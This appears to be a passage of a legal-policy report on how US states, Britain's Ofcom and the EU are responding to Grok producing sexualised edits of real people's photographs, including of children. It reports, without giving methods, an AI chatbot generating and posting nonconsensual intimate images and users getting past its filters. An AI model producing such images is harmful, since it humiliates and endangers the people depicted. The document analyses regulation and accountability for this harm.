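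### The Virginia and Oregon suits

Jay Jones and Dan Rayfield, the Democratic attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, filed separate but similar suits on 23 November 2026. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue businesses on the public's behalf. Both suits named SpaceX, X Corp. and xAI. Baltimore had sued largely the same companies in March.

| | Virginia | Oregon | Baltimore |
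|---|---|---|---|
| Court | State court in Richmond | State court in Multnomah County | City circuit court, then federal court |
| Law | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | City Consumer Protection Ordinance |
| Penalties sought | $2,500 for each wilful violation | An amount for each violation, to be requested at trial | The maximum for each violation |
| Other money | Profits from the violations | Profits from the violations, and legal fees | Profits from the violations, and restitution |
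| Orders sought | No further violations | A permanent injunction | Changes to Grok's design and marketing |

Both states argue that the weak safeguards were a business decision. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard protections to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users, as Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, an Associated Press article. According to Grok's published instructions, which Virginia cites, the chatbot should "assume good intent", and words such as "teenage" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. As in the San José class action, though, the instructions may not have applied to image edits.

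Oregon says Grok lacked adequate testing for misuse before release, filters on requests and outputs, independent evaluations, and monitoring of how users bypassed its limits. xAI told Canada's Privacy Commissioner that it had filters, so Oregon will probably have to show that the filters were inadequate rather than missing.

Oregon also cites reports of suspected child exploitation that X Corp. and xAI sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to Silverman, these rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The 88% rise fits the state's account but doesn't show how many illegal images Grok made, because the total includes ordinary uploads to X and the companies may have looked harder once the scandal began.

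Each case also concerns what the companies said. Oregon cites X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation. Virginia says X made false or misleading statements in January about stopping Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes, because users could still make such pictures on the separate website and app. X could answer that its announcement covered only the Grok account. The Delft study gives Virginia a better argument, because it found hundreds of edits on the Grok account itself in February and March that made clothing more revealing.

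The companies' potential penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The Virginia Attorney General's Office says it is acting for "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X". If the court counted each account holder as one violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for every million account holders, but it could be a few thousand dollars if the court counted only the misleading statements.

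In August 2026, Virginia announced a settlement with Meta, another social media company, that guaranteed the state $353 million, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office (2026). That case took nearly three years and also relied on a federal children's privacy law, so it is only a loose guide to what the Grok suit could bring in.

### The companies' reply

X published a statement the same day, and a spokesperson emailed it to Newsweek. In it, X called sexual content involving minors, whether real or generated, "abhorrent" and said that such content and explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok. X blamed users who deliberately broke the terms of service.

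The company says it "acted promptly" when it found people misusing Grok Imagine earlier in the year. It says its protections are designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people, and that it keeps testing and adjusting them as abusers change tactics. Classifiers screen every request before Grok makes an image and check every result afterwards. The company says it acts against the accounts of people who try to defeat these protections, notifies the police, and wants them prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law". It has also brought at least three federal suits against users, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), a longer version of the Associated Press report.

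This statement is much more serious than the "Legacy Media Lies" message of January, and critics had asked for the screening it describes. But the claim to have acted promptly is hard to accept, because the companies took 17 days after learning of the problem to announce a ban on undressing edits. The companies also promise to refuse "explicit" images, but that term may not cover the underwear and swimwear pictures that made up so much of the surge.

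The statement doesn't address the allegation that earlier safety claims misled consumers. It may even strengthen the states' case, because "every prompt" and "every output" are factual claims that a court can check against the company's records.

### Why sue under consumer protection law?

Section 230 can protect platforms from suits over users' posts, which has complicated the private cases, but a state can largely avoid it by suing over a company's own promises. If X announces that Grok can no longer put real people in bikinis, and Grok still does, X itself has made a false statement. The state can then win without settling whether the picture was the user's speech or xAI's. In *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), the city argues in its complaint that its claims arise from the companies' "own deceptive and unfair commercial conduct".

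Deception and unfairness are separate wrongs. A business deceives consumers if it makes a false claim, or leaves out something important, in a way that tends to mislead them. Under the Maryland law that Baltimore's ordinance follows, the city doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the claim or suffered a loss. A practice can be unfair without any false claim if it seriously injures consumers in a way they can't reasonably avoid. Baltimore argues that people can't protect themselves from Grok by being careful, because a stranger can have it alter their photographs without their knowledge.

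States also avoid several problems that have held up private plaintiffs. They don't need a court to approve a class or assess each woman's distress. A state enforcing its own law hasn't agreed to X's terms of service, so the clause that sent St. Clair's case to Texas shouldn't apply. And because the promise X announced in January mentioned bikinis, a suit over it can cover pictures that fall outside a law limited to nudity.

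The approach also has weaknesses. "Zero tolerance" may mean only that X forbids something and punishes the people it catches, and courts often treat vague assurances as statements of aims rather than of fact. Baltimore also quotes Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, who told the US Senate in written testimony in January 2024 that the policy could cover computer-generated images. But Grok had no image generator until August 2024, so its pictures can't have made her testimony false when she gave it. The city would have to show that X kept making the same promise once Grok was producing images that broke it.

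The most specific statement Baltimore quotes is that "spicy" mode did not support uploading photographs of real people. The statement comes from a website that doesn't appear to belong to xAI, though it would be damaging if xAI had published it.

Section 230 could also still bar a state's claim if a judge decides that the claim is really about posts X failed to remove. It barred the claims against Google over scam apps, although the states can point out that xAI itself built Grok.

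Even a complete victory under consumer law might do little for the women in the pictures. It mainly protects X's customers, and someone who never used X was not misled by its promises. Penalties normally go to the government rather than to the women.

### California, the 35 attorneys general and Baltimore

California was the first state to act. On 14 January its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into what he called an "avalanche" of material (Berg, *Calif. AG Probes 'Avalanche' Of Grok-Created Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Two days later he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, saying that it was breaking state law and demanding that it immediately stop the creation and distribution of nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). xAI had five days to respond (ConsumerAffairs,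 *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*). Such a letter warns of legal action but doesn't bind a company as a court order would. When xAI tried to pause the San José class action months later, KQED still described California's case as an investigation and mentioned no outcome.

On 23 January, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI. According to *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, the attorneys general accepted that other AI platforms had similar problems and that users were also to blame, but said Grok "merits special attention". They noted that xAI's recent limits seemed to have reduced the number of images, and asked for proof that the limits worked.

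According to the North Carolina Department of Justice, the letter demanded that xAI make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual sexual images, eliminate those it had already made, act against the users responsible, and let X users decide whether Grok can edit their content. The last demand would have helped the most people, because a woman could have stopped Grok from editing her photographs without relying on a filter to recognise a sexual request.

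The letter had no legal force, and the Reuters and Delft findings show that xAI had still not met the first demand in February and March. Oregon and Virginia both signed the letter, according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* images. They sued ten months later.

Baltimore moved faster, filing its complaint on 24 March. Technical.ly called it the first municipality to challenge Grok. The city passed its consumer law only in 2023 and had already used it against the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel. Technical.ly expected a difficult case, partly because states usually lead this kind of enforcement. The complaint also has some careless passages. One says that the New York Times's estimate of 1.8 million images included men and children, when the estimate covered only women.

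Baltimore's case had moved to federal court by 28 May, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *Baltimore City's Suit Against Musk Heads To Federal Court*. Companies often prefer federal court, and the defendants may try the same move in Virginia and Oregon. Federal judges sometimes send such cases back to state court. In September, one returned Florida's consumer protection suit against OpenAI, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. That ruling doesn't bind judges elsewhere, but it shows that a suit about AI doesn't automatically belong in federal court.

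### Minnesota's ban on the tools

Minnesota took a more direct approach by banning websites and apps from offering nudification at all. Lawmakers approved the ban by 197 votes to 1, and it became law on 7 May 2026. Fortune (2026) described it as the first such state law. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted free speech and "the tools of visual expression" too broadly.

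On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI nudification while xAI's lawsuit against it continued. He found that the public interest strongly favoured the state, and that xAI would have sued sooner if it had truly feared serious harm, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He did not make a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

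*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the ban had changed Grok in the state before that ruling. But a federal appeals court has since sided with xAI and put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The pause probably came after Frank's ruling, because officials could still enforce the ban in early September. Other states considering a ban now have good reason to wait for the outcome of the appeal.

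### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, before the surge. It has two parts, which took effect a year apart.

The criminal part, in force since May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers AI fakes that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from a real picture. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the image wasn't a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

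The other part has applied to platforms since May 2026. Once the person depicted sends a valid request, a platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. A woman whose request X ignored could complain to the FTC but couldn't sue X under the Act.

Both parts depend on the same definition. An image is intimate if it shows a person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or an adult woman's or adolescent girl's uncovered nipple. It also counts if it shows sexual fluids on or coming from the person's body, or sexually explicit conduct. An ordinary bikini covers all of those body parts, so a fake image of a woman standing in one can be humiliating and made without her consent, and still fall outside the Act. Some of Grok's edits would qualify,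 including those that showed full nudity or added fluids to a clothed woman's face. Transparent clothing is harder to classify, because a court would have to decide whether a body part visible through fabric is "uncovered".

Even today, the removal duty probably wouldn't cover the bikini picture that Jane Doe, the San José plaintiff, kept reporting to X.

The Act also punishes only publishing and threats, so someone who uses the Grok app to undress a colleague in a photo and keeps the result private commits no offence under it. Separate federal laws on CSAM do cover making and possessing sexual images of children. Prosecuting xAI itself would be difficult. Section 230 gives no protection from federal criminal charges, but prosecutors would have to prove that the company knowingly published particular images, which Grok posted automatically.

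Rankin's account of the November suits mentions bans and investigations abroad but no federal case against the companies. The FTC could still bring one if X fails to meet the removal duty. For bikini pictures, though, it would probably have to rely on its general power over deceptive and unfair practices, much as the states have done.

### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue over sexually explicit AI fakes of themselves. The Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026, having passed an earlier version in July 2024 that died in the House of Representatives. The bill therefore predates the backlash against X, although Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* says that senators introduced it afterwards. The 2026 bill needs the House's approval and the president's signature before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027,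 or it will have to be reintroduced.

The bill would set damages of at least $150,000, so a woman wouldn't have to prove how much money her distress was worth. But it is aimed at people who knowingly make, share or solicit the fakes, and it defines an intimate image in much the same way as the Take It Down Act. It would be more useful for identifying and suing a user who asked for a nude image than for suing xAI over an image of someone in a bikini.

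### Does regulation reduce the abuse?

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University studied three forums where people share sexual deepfakes. Their main finding was that new American regulation did not suppress activity there. Baltimore cites the study in its complaint to show how easily such images spread once someone has made them.

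The finding is weak evidence about the removal duty, because the study came out in February 2026, three months before the FTC could enforce that duty. It is also a poor guide to how X would respond. People who join a forum for sexual deepfakes have already sought out the material, and they can move to another site under a new name. Most of the Grok users in the Delft study seem to have been far less committed. X is much easier to hold to account than an anonymous forum because it has a known owner, offices and income from advertisers and subscribers. The number of public images on X fell sharply after the pressure in January.

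## What has Britain done?

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026, but by early December it had neither fined the company nor announced whether it thought X had broken the law. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect people in Britain from illegal content. This gives Ofcom a more direct tool than American states had, since they had to rely largely on what X had promised its customers. But the Act sets out a slow procedure and doesn't let Ofcom investigate the making of illegal images on the standalone Grok website and app. Ministers are still working on rules to cover those services.

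### What the Online Safety Act requires

The Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, mainly regulates search engines, sites that publish pornography, and services like X where users share content. X must assess the risk that people in Britain will come across illegal content, and update the assessment before making any significant change to the service. It must also take proportionate steps to stop people seeing "priority" illegal content, which includes nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM, and remove such content quickly once it knows about it. X must give users an easy way to report it. Other duties protect children from pornography, including through age checks.

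These duties concern X's systems rather than individual posts. To prove that X broke the law, Ofcom has to show that X's precautions were inadequate, and one illegal picture wouldn't be enough by itself. Ofcom doesn't tell platforms which pictures to delete.

The duties on illegal content took effect in mid-March 2025. The Grok account became able to edit photographs about a month later, and X added the "Edit image" button in December. Letting anyone alter a stranger's photograph looks like a significant change, so X probably had to reassess the risk both times. Ofcom hasn't announced whether it did. X didn't mention Grok in its risk reports to the European Union, which is some reason to doubt that it did, though a different law governs those reports.

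If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order X to take specific steps and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, Ofcom can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

### The investigation of X

| Stage | What happens | Timing in X's case |
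|---|---|---|
| Initial assessment | Ofcom asks for an explanation and reviews the available evidence | 5–12 January |
| Evidence gathering | Ofcom demands information and analyses it | From January, and still under way on 14 October |
| Provisional decision | Ofcom sets out its case if it has reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law | None announced by early December |
| Company's response | X can answer the case in full | Not reached |
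| Final decision | Ofcom rules, and can impose a fine or order changes | Not reached |

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain itself, and X met the deadline. When Ofcom opened its investigation the following Monday, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that the public and the victims "will not accept any delay" (Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X after reports AI chatbot Grok used to create sexualised images*).

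Ofcom has not published a timetable for the later stages. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said only that such investigations typically take months. By then it had sent X legally binding requests for information, and companies can be fined for late, incomplete or inaccurate answers. Ministers can't speed up the decision. In April the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that enforcement was "a matter for Ofcom alone", in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026).

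In its October update, Ofcom narrowed the case after X had closed the gap in its age checks for pornography. To speed up the rest of the case, it stopped investigating whether X had broken the duties that specifically protect children, including the duty to assess risks to them. Ofcom made no finding on those duties and may return to them if new information emerges.

This seems a reasonable trade, since the gap in the age checks had little to do with Grok. But it means X may never face a ruling on a fault it fixed only after Ofcom pointed it out.

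Ofcom must now decide whether it has reasonable grounds to believe that X failed in its remaining duties, which cover how X assessed the risk of illegal content, kept such content from spreading, and handled reports and complaints. The duty on reports and complaints could matter a good deal to the women whose reports X rejected.

The investigation covers the spread of the images on X but not the use of Grok to make them. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that the offence of creating such images was not yet in force when the investigation began. This limit matters less for the public replies, because the Grok account published each picture as soon as it had made it.

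Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, responded to criticism that the regulator had been slow when he appeared before a committee of MPs on 20 October. He said that Ofcom had to write codes of practice before it could measure companies against them, and that much of its work was legally disputed. On Grok and nudification, he said, "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know; it just appeared" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). 404 Media had described the practice eight months before Ofcom contacted X, although only X could supply the details of its safeguards.

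Cheshire also said X had changed its behaviour. He didn't say how, but in May X had made public commitments about illegal hate and terrorist content. By October it had met its targets for reviewing reports of such content faster, although The News International reports that Ofcom still had concerns about how X handled that content. The targets didn't cover intimate images.

### Why the law treats the Grok app differently

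The Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it can't generate pornography. Ofcom explained in February that even when a chatbot is covered, a picture it makes without searching the internet is generally covered only if the picture is pornographic or users can share it with other users of the chatbot.

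The same picture of a woman undressed by Grok can therefore fall under different rules depending on where someone makes it. X's duties on illegal content apply if the picture appears in a reply on X, but not if a user makes it in the Grok app and keeps it there. If the picture is pornographic, xAI must have age checks to keep children from seeing it, but these checks don't protect the woman in the picture.

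Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service over the creation of illegal images. It kept questioning xAI about the risks and considered whether to investigate the company's age checks separately. Ofcom did not explain in its statement how it treated the links that let Grok users share their pictures, and those links arguably brought some of the images within the Act.

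The gap mattered because the most graphic material came from the website and app. Keir Starmer, who was prime minister during the surge, announced a plan to close it, though a City AM headline on 16 February said he had already done so. The government then added a power to its Crime and Policing Bill, which became law on 29 April, according to the government's page on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The power lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, as Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains, but the gap remains until they do so.

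Ministers began consulting on those regulations on 8 December. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government is seeking views only on how to close the gap, and proposes a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. Companies would have to assess and reduce the risk of their service producing illegal content, and would face the same maximum fines as X does now. The proposals also cover image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf.

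The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The new duties will therefore take effect more than a year after the surge.

### Why Ofcom can't quickly block a service

Indonesia blocked Grok within days. Ofcom cannot do that without a court order, and the conditions for getting one are strict. Oliver Griffiths, who is in charge of online safety at Ofcom, sets out the difficulties in *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter of 6 October to a House of Lords committee.

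Ofcom can seek a court order only while a service is still breaking its duties. If the company fixes the problem, or blocks British users itself, Ofcom can't seek an order to guard against the problem coming back. X announced new restrictions two days after the investigation opened, which would have complicated any attempt to get an order.

The Act allows an interim order before an investigation ends, but Ofcom must show that the company is probably breaking the law and that the harm is too serious to wait. Griffiths says that showing a probable breach takes about as much evidence as a full order would, so the interim route saves little time.

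Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom apply for a blocking order once it has grounds to suspect a breach, if the matter is urgent and the public could suffer serious harm. He also suggests allowing orders against services that have stopped breaking the law but could easily start again, and orders that extend automatically to copies of a blocked site. A court would still have to approve each block, so he raises the possibility of a new power for Ofcom to order urgent temporary measures directly.

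That last power would have been the most useful in January. Ofcom could perhaps have told X to stop Grok from publishing edited images of real people while it investigated, without restricting the rest of the network. The power would need firm limits, because Ofcom would be giving orders before it had proved anything.

By October, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 companies under the Act, worth more than £7 million in total, but only two companies had paid. They had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total. Most of the companies were small and based abroad, some of them set up to avoid enforcement. Griffiths expects large companies to pay more often because they usually have property in Britain that bailiffs can seize, so the record so far is a weak guide to whether X would pay.

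### New measures against intimate images

While the investigation continued, Ofcom also told platforms in general to do more about intimate images. Its *Statement* (2026), published on 18 May, recommended hash matching for services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse, with some variation by size and type. In hash matching, a computer turns a known image into a short digital identifier, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of other images on the service. The government's *Explanatory memorandum* points out that this lets platforms find copies without having people look at every upload.

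On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had until 30 September to put hash matching in place or prove that their other systems worked. It opened an enforcement programme the same day to monitor the companies. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* describes hash matching as a way of finding pictures whose legality the platform must then judge.

Hash matching would have done little to stop the surge, because Grok's pictures were new. It is more useful once a woman has reported a fake and its hash is on a list. A platform can then stop other users from uploading it again, so she does not have to find and report every copy.

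The Crime and Policing Act adds a duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours and makes those who fail to comply personally liable under criminal law, according to *Online Safety*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The American Take It Down Act sets the same time limit but doesn't make managers personally liable for missing it.

### Is it censorship?

In January, Starmer refused to rule out a ban on X. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor people, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican US congresswoman, threatened to seek sanctions against Britain if it blocked X.

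A ban on X was less close than the row suggested. Under the Online Safety Act, ministers can't block X, and Ofcom needs a court order to do so. The court must find that the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in Britain. Ministers could have asked Parliament for a new law to block X, but the powers they took in April were for regulating AI services.

Musk's objection has some force against a block, which would cut people in Britain off from much lawful speech, including political argument and news, because of what one feature produced. Ofcom partly agrees. It said in February that the law sets a high bar for blocking and that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely, given their effect on freedom of expression.

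The objection is much weaker against the investigation. Sharing an intimate image of someone without her consent was already a crime in Britain, whether or not AI had made it, and so was possessing sexual images of children. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom launches formal investigation X Grok sexualised imagery* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down child sexual abuse material, said it had found "criminal imagery" of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. Expecting X to keep such pictures off its network doesn't suppress an opinion. The Act also doesn't make X restrict what people in other countries can see.

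Some of Grok's pictures were probably lawful, and a filter broad enough to catch every undressing edit will also block some jokes about politicians. X accepted this when it imposed its own ban on 14 January. If that ban was not censorship, it is hard to see why a narrower British rule against illegal images would be.

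## Did X break European Union law?

X probably broke EU law by letting Grok edit and post other people's photographs without first properly assessing the risks, but no authority has ruled on this. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a case about Grok under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January 2026 but had not announced any preliminary findings by early December. A separate EU ban on nudification systems began to apply on 2 December, eleven months after the surge, so it does not cover it. Criminal investigators in France and Ireland, and Ireland's data protection regulator, are examining Grok under other laws.

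### What the DSA requires

The DSA's strictest duties apply to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X reported more than 94 million in 2025 and has been on the Commission's list since April 2023. Each year, such a platform must go through four steps:

1. It identifies the serious risks its service creates in the EU, whether they come from the service's design, from related systems such as algorithms, or from how people use it.
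2. It assesses how likely and how severe each risk is.
3. It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks.
4. It reports on all this to the Commission, and later publishes a version of the report.

It must also make an extra assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Independent auditors check the work. If a platform fails in these duties, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine for X would be far higher if the Commission counted SpaceX's revenue.

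The risks include gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being as well as illegal content, so a bikini picture that falls outside the American Take It Down Act can still matter under the DSA. But the pictures alone don't prove a breach of either the DSA or Britain's Online Safety Act.

X's third yearly report shows how a platform does this. X (2025) made 13 separate assessments. In each, it rated how likely a harm was and how severe, taking into account how grave it was, how many people it reached and whether anyone could undo it. Together these gave the risk before any precautions. X then graded its precautions and calculated the remaining risk.

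| Risk | Without precautions | X's grade for its precautions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | High | Managed | Low |
| Gender-based violence, including nonconsensual nudity | High | Defined | Medium |
| Harm to minors using X | Medium | Managed | Low |

"Managed" is a better grade than "defined". X rated the risk of CSAM as low because it trusted its precautions, which included scanning uploads for known illegal images and permanently suspending most offenders. Because the scanning looked for known images, it would have missed new ones made by Grok.

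DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed the first nineteen audit reports under the DSA and found that X was the only company to receive any negative opinions from its auditors on its risk duties. The standard was fairly easy to meet, since auditors mostly checked whether the right procedures and documents existed. The reports date from 2024, before the Grok account could edit photographs, so they are evidence of X's general record but not of how it handled Grok.

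### The Commission's case over Grok

The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network, including the spread of manipulated sexual images. It is also checking whether X submitted a special risk report on Grok's features before launching them. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risks "seem to have materialised". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the case would determine whether X had treated Europeans' rights "as collateral damage of its service", as quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026).

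That was strong language for the start of a case, but opening a case doesn't establish a breach. The Commission is still gathering evidence and can use information requests, interviews and inspections. Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) reports that the Commission also said it might impose interim measures if X made no "meaningful adjustments". It has not announced any over Grok. Ofcom has asked for a similar power to act quickly. X's restrictions of 14 January presumably made interim measures harder to justify, although CBS reporters found that verified X users in the EU could still use Grok to undress people in images on the day the case opened.

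The next formal step would be preliminary findings, in which the Commission sets out why it believes a company broke the law. The Commission took this step against Meta on 3 December, when it announced preliminary findings that the company had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements. Meta can now read the Commission's file and reply in writing, while a board of national regulators gives its view. The Commission can make a final decision and impose a fine only after that, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

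The Commission had opened those proceedings against Meta in April 2024, more than two and a half years earlier. Its first case against X took two years to produce a fine. Ten months without findings on Grok is therefore normal for the Commission.

The Commission has several matters open against X, and news reports can make them hard to tell apart.

| Matter | Opened | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
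|---|---|---|---|
| First DSA case | December 2023 | Deceptive blue checkmarks, among other things | €120 million fine, which X is challenging in court; action plan approved in July 2026 |
| Recommender systems | Part of the 2023 case, extended on 26 January 2026 | How X chooses which posts to show people, including its switch to a system based on Grok | Open |
| Grok's images | 26 January 2026 | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features | Open, with no preliminary findings |

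The action plan approved in July deals with the breaches for which the Commission fined X €120 million in 2025, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). That fine came before the surge in Grok's sexualised images, so neither the fine nor the plan settles anything about them. A headline such as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) could wrongly suggest that X had resolved all its disputes with the EU.

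### What X's risk reports left out

None of X's first three yearly reports mentioned Grok. In a 3 December summary of her forthcoming study of these reports, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and the DSA covers both. She wants the Commission to clarify what counts as a related system. Otherwise, a platform could avoid assessing its riskiest feature by leaving it out of the report.

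The third report supports her. It discusses generative AI as an outside tool that people might use to create illegal or abusive content, "which may then be disseminated on our Platform". That description doesn't fit the Grok account, which posted its own pictures.

The report covers the year to 30 June 2025. By then the Grok account could edit photographs and 404 Media had exposed the undressing requests, so X can't say that all of this happened later. X also acknowledged "a few incidents", on its own network and elsewhere, in which AI tools appeared to raise the risk of gender-based violence, but it didn't say what they were.

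X also admitted to a weakness that mattered a good deal six months later. Its precautions against gender-based violence got the lower grade because there was "no proactive enforcement" against nonconsensual nudity, meaning that X mostly waited for someone to report a picture. X had connected its systems to StopNCII, a hash-matching service, but StopNCII finds only images that someone has already registered. X's published plans for further measures in this area concerned health and self-harm and did not mention nonconsensual images.

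Vergnolle also argues that X took too narrow a view of protecting children. Its reports concentrated on checking users' ages and controlling what minors could access. These measures would not help a child who does not use X but whose photograph someone else alters.

Vergnolle goes too far in counting all of CCDH's roughly 23,000 sexualised images of children as CSAM, since some may not be illegal. This weakens her claim that illegality is hardly in doubt in this case. It matters much less to her argument about the reports, because X had to assess harm to women and children whether or not a particular image was illegal.

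The Commission has already fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for a similar fault, after finding that Temu had assessed online shopping in general rather than the risks of its own service. In preliminary findings, it also called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for CCDH, Sarah K (2026) concludes that the Commission now expects platforms to show how their own systems contribute to harm. CCDH campaigns for tougher enforcement, but the decisions it describes are the Commission's own. Like Temu's remarks about shopping, X's remarks about generative AI look general.

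### How X could defend itself

X's best argument is that its yearly report describes the service as it stood around 30 June 2025, nearly six months before the "Edit image" button and the surge. The DSA requires platforms to assess risks, but doesn't require a report to name every feature. X did discuss AI-generated CSAM and AI-generated intimate images, and said it enforced its rules on them regardless of which tool made them. The following year's report is the natural place to cover the events of January.

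X may also have assessed Grok in a document it hasn't published. It says in the report that all its products go through safety checks before launch, and that it separately evaluates those likely to have a critical impact. If X sent the Commission such an evaluation of Grok in time, that part of the case would largely fail, and Vergnolle's reading of the yearly reports would look much less damaging. But the Commission knows what it received and still chose to investigate the point, so a complete and timely report on Grok is unlikely.

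X could also argue that xAI, not X, developed Grok. (SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) describes Grok as a tool made by the provider of X, without distinguishing the two companies.) This is a good argument for the standalone website and app, where people make pictures without using X, but a poor one for the public replies. Those pictures appeared on X at the request of its users, and the DSA covers risks from how people use a service as well as from its design.

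X can also point to its January restrictions and to the fall in revealing images that AI Forensics found that month. Both should help X if the Commission considers a fine. But they don't show that X assessed the danger before giving millions of people the tool, and the accusation that it didn't will be the hardest for X to answer. It is less clear whether X's safeguards were adequate, because the best evidence is in company records that only X and the Commission are likely to see.

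### The ban on nudification systems

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending it, mainly to simplify its rules and delay some of them. After the surge six weeks later, members of the European Parliament added a ban on nudification to the amendments. Negotiators agreed on the text in May 2026, and it became law in July as Regulation 2026/1744, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Companies had until 2 December to prepare.

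*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that the Act now prohibits anyone from marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in "sexually explicit activities", without that person's consent. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and cover that particular picture. A companion provision prohibits systems that generate or alter CSAM, regardless of consent.

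Read alone, those words might seem to outlaw any image generator that someone had once misused. The ban is narrower than that. According to Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), which describes the deal reached in May, it applies in three situations:

- A company puts a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such material.
- A company puts a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such material.
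- A deployer, meaning an organisation or professional that uses an AI system in its work, uses one to make such material.

Dedicated undressing apps fall into the first group. Grok has many other uses, so it could fall only into the second. That second group makes the ban relevant to every general image tool sold in Europe.

The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains that the ban applies to deployers only when they use a system in order to make the prohibited material. X would therefore have a good defence if a regulator treated it merely as a business using xAI's tool, since it could say that it offered Grok for ordinary conversation and editing. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity, so a man who uses Grok at home to undress a colleague in a photograph doesn't break the ban, though he may be committing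 a crime under national law.

### What counts as a reasonable safeguard?

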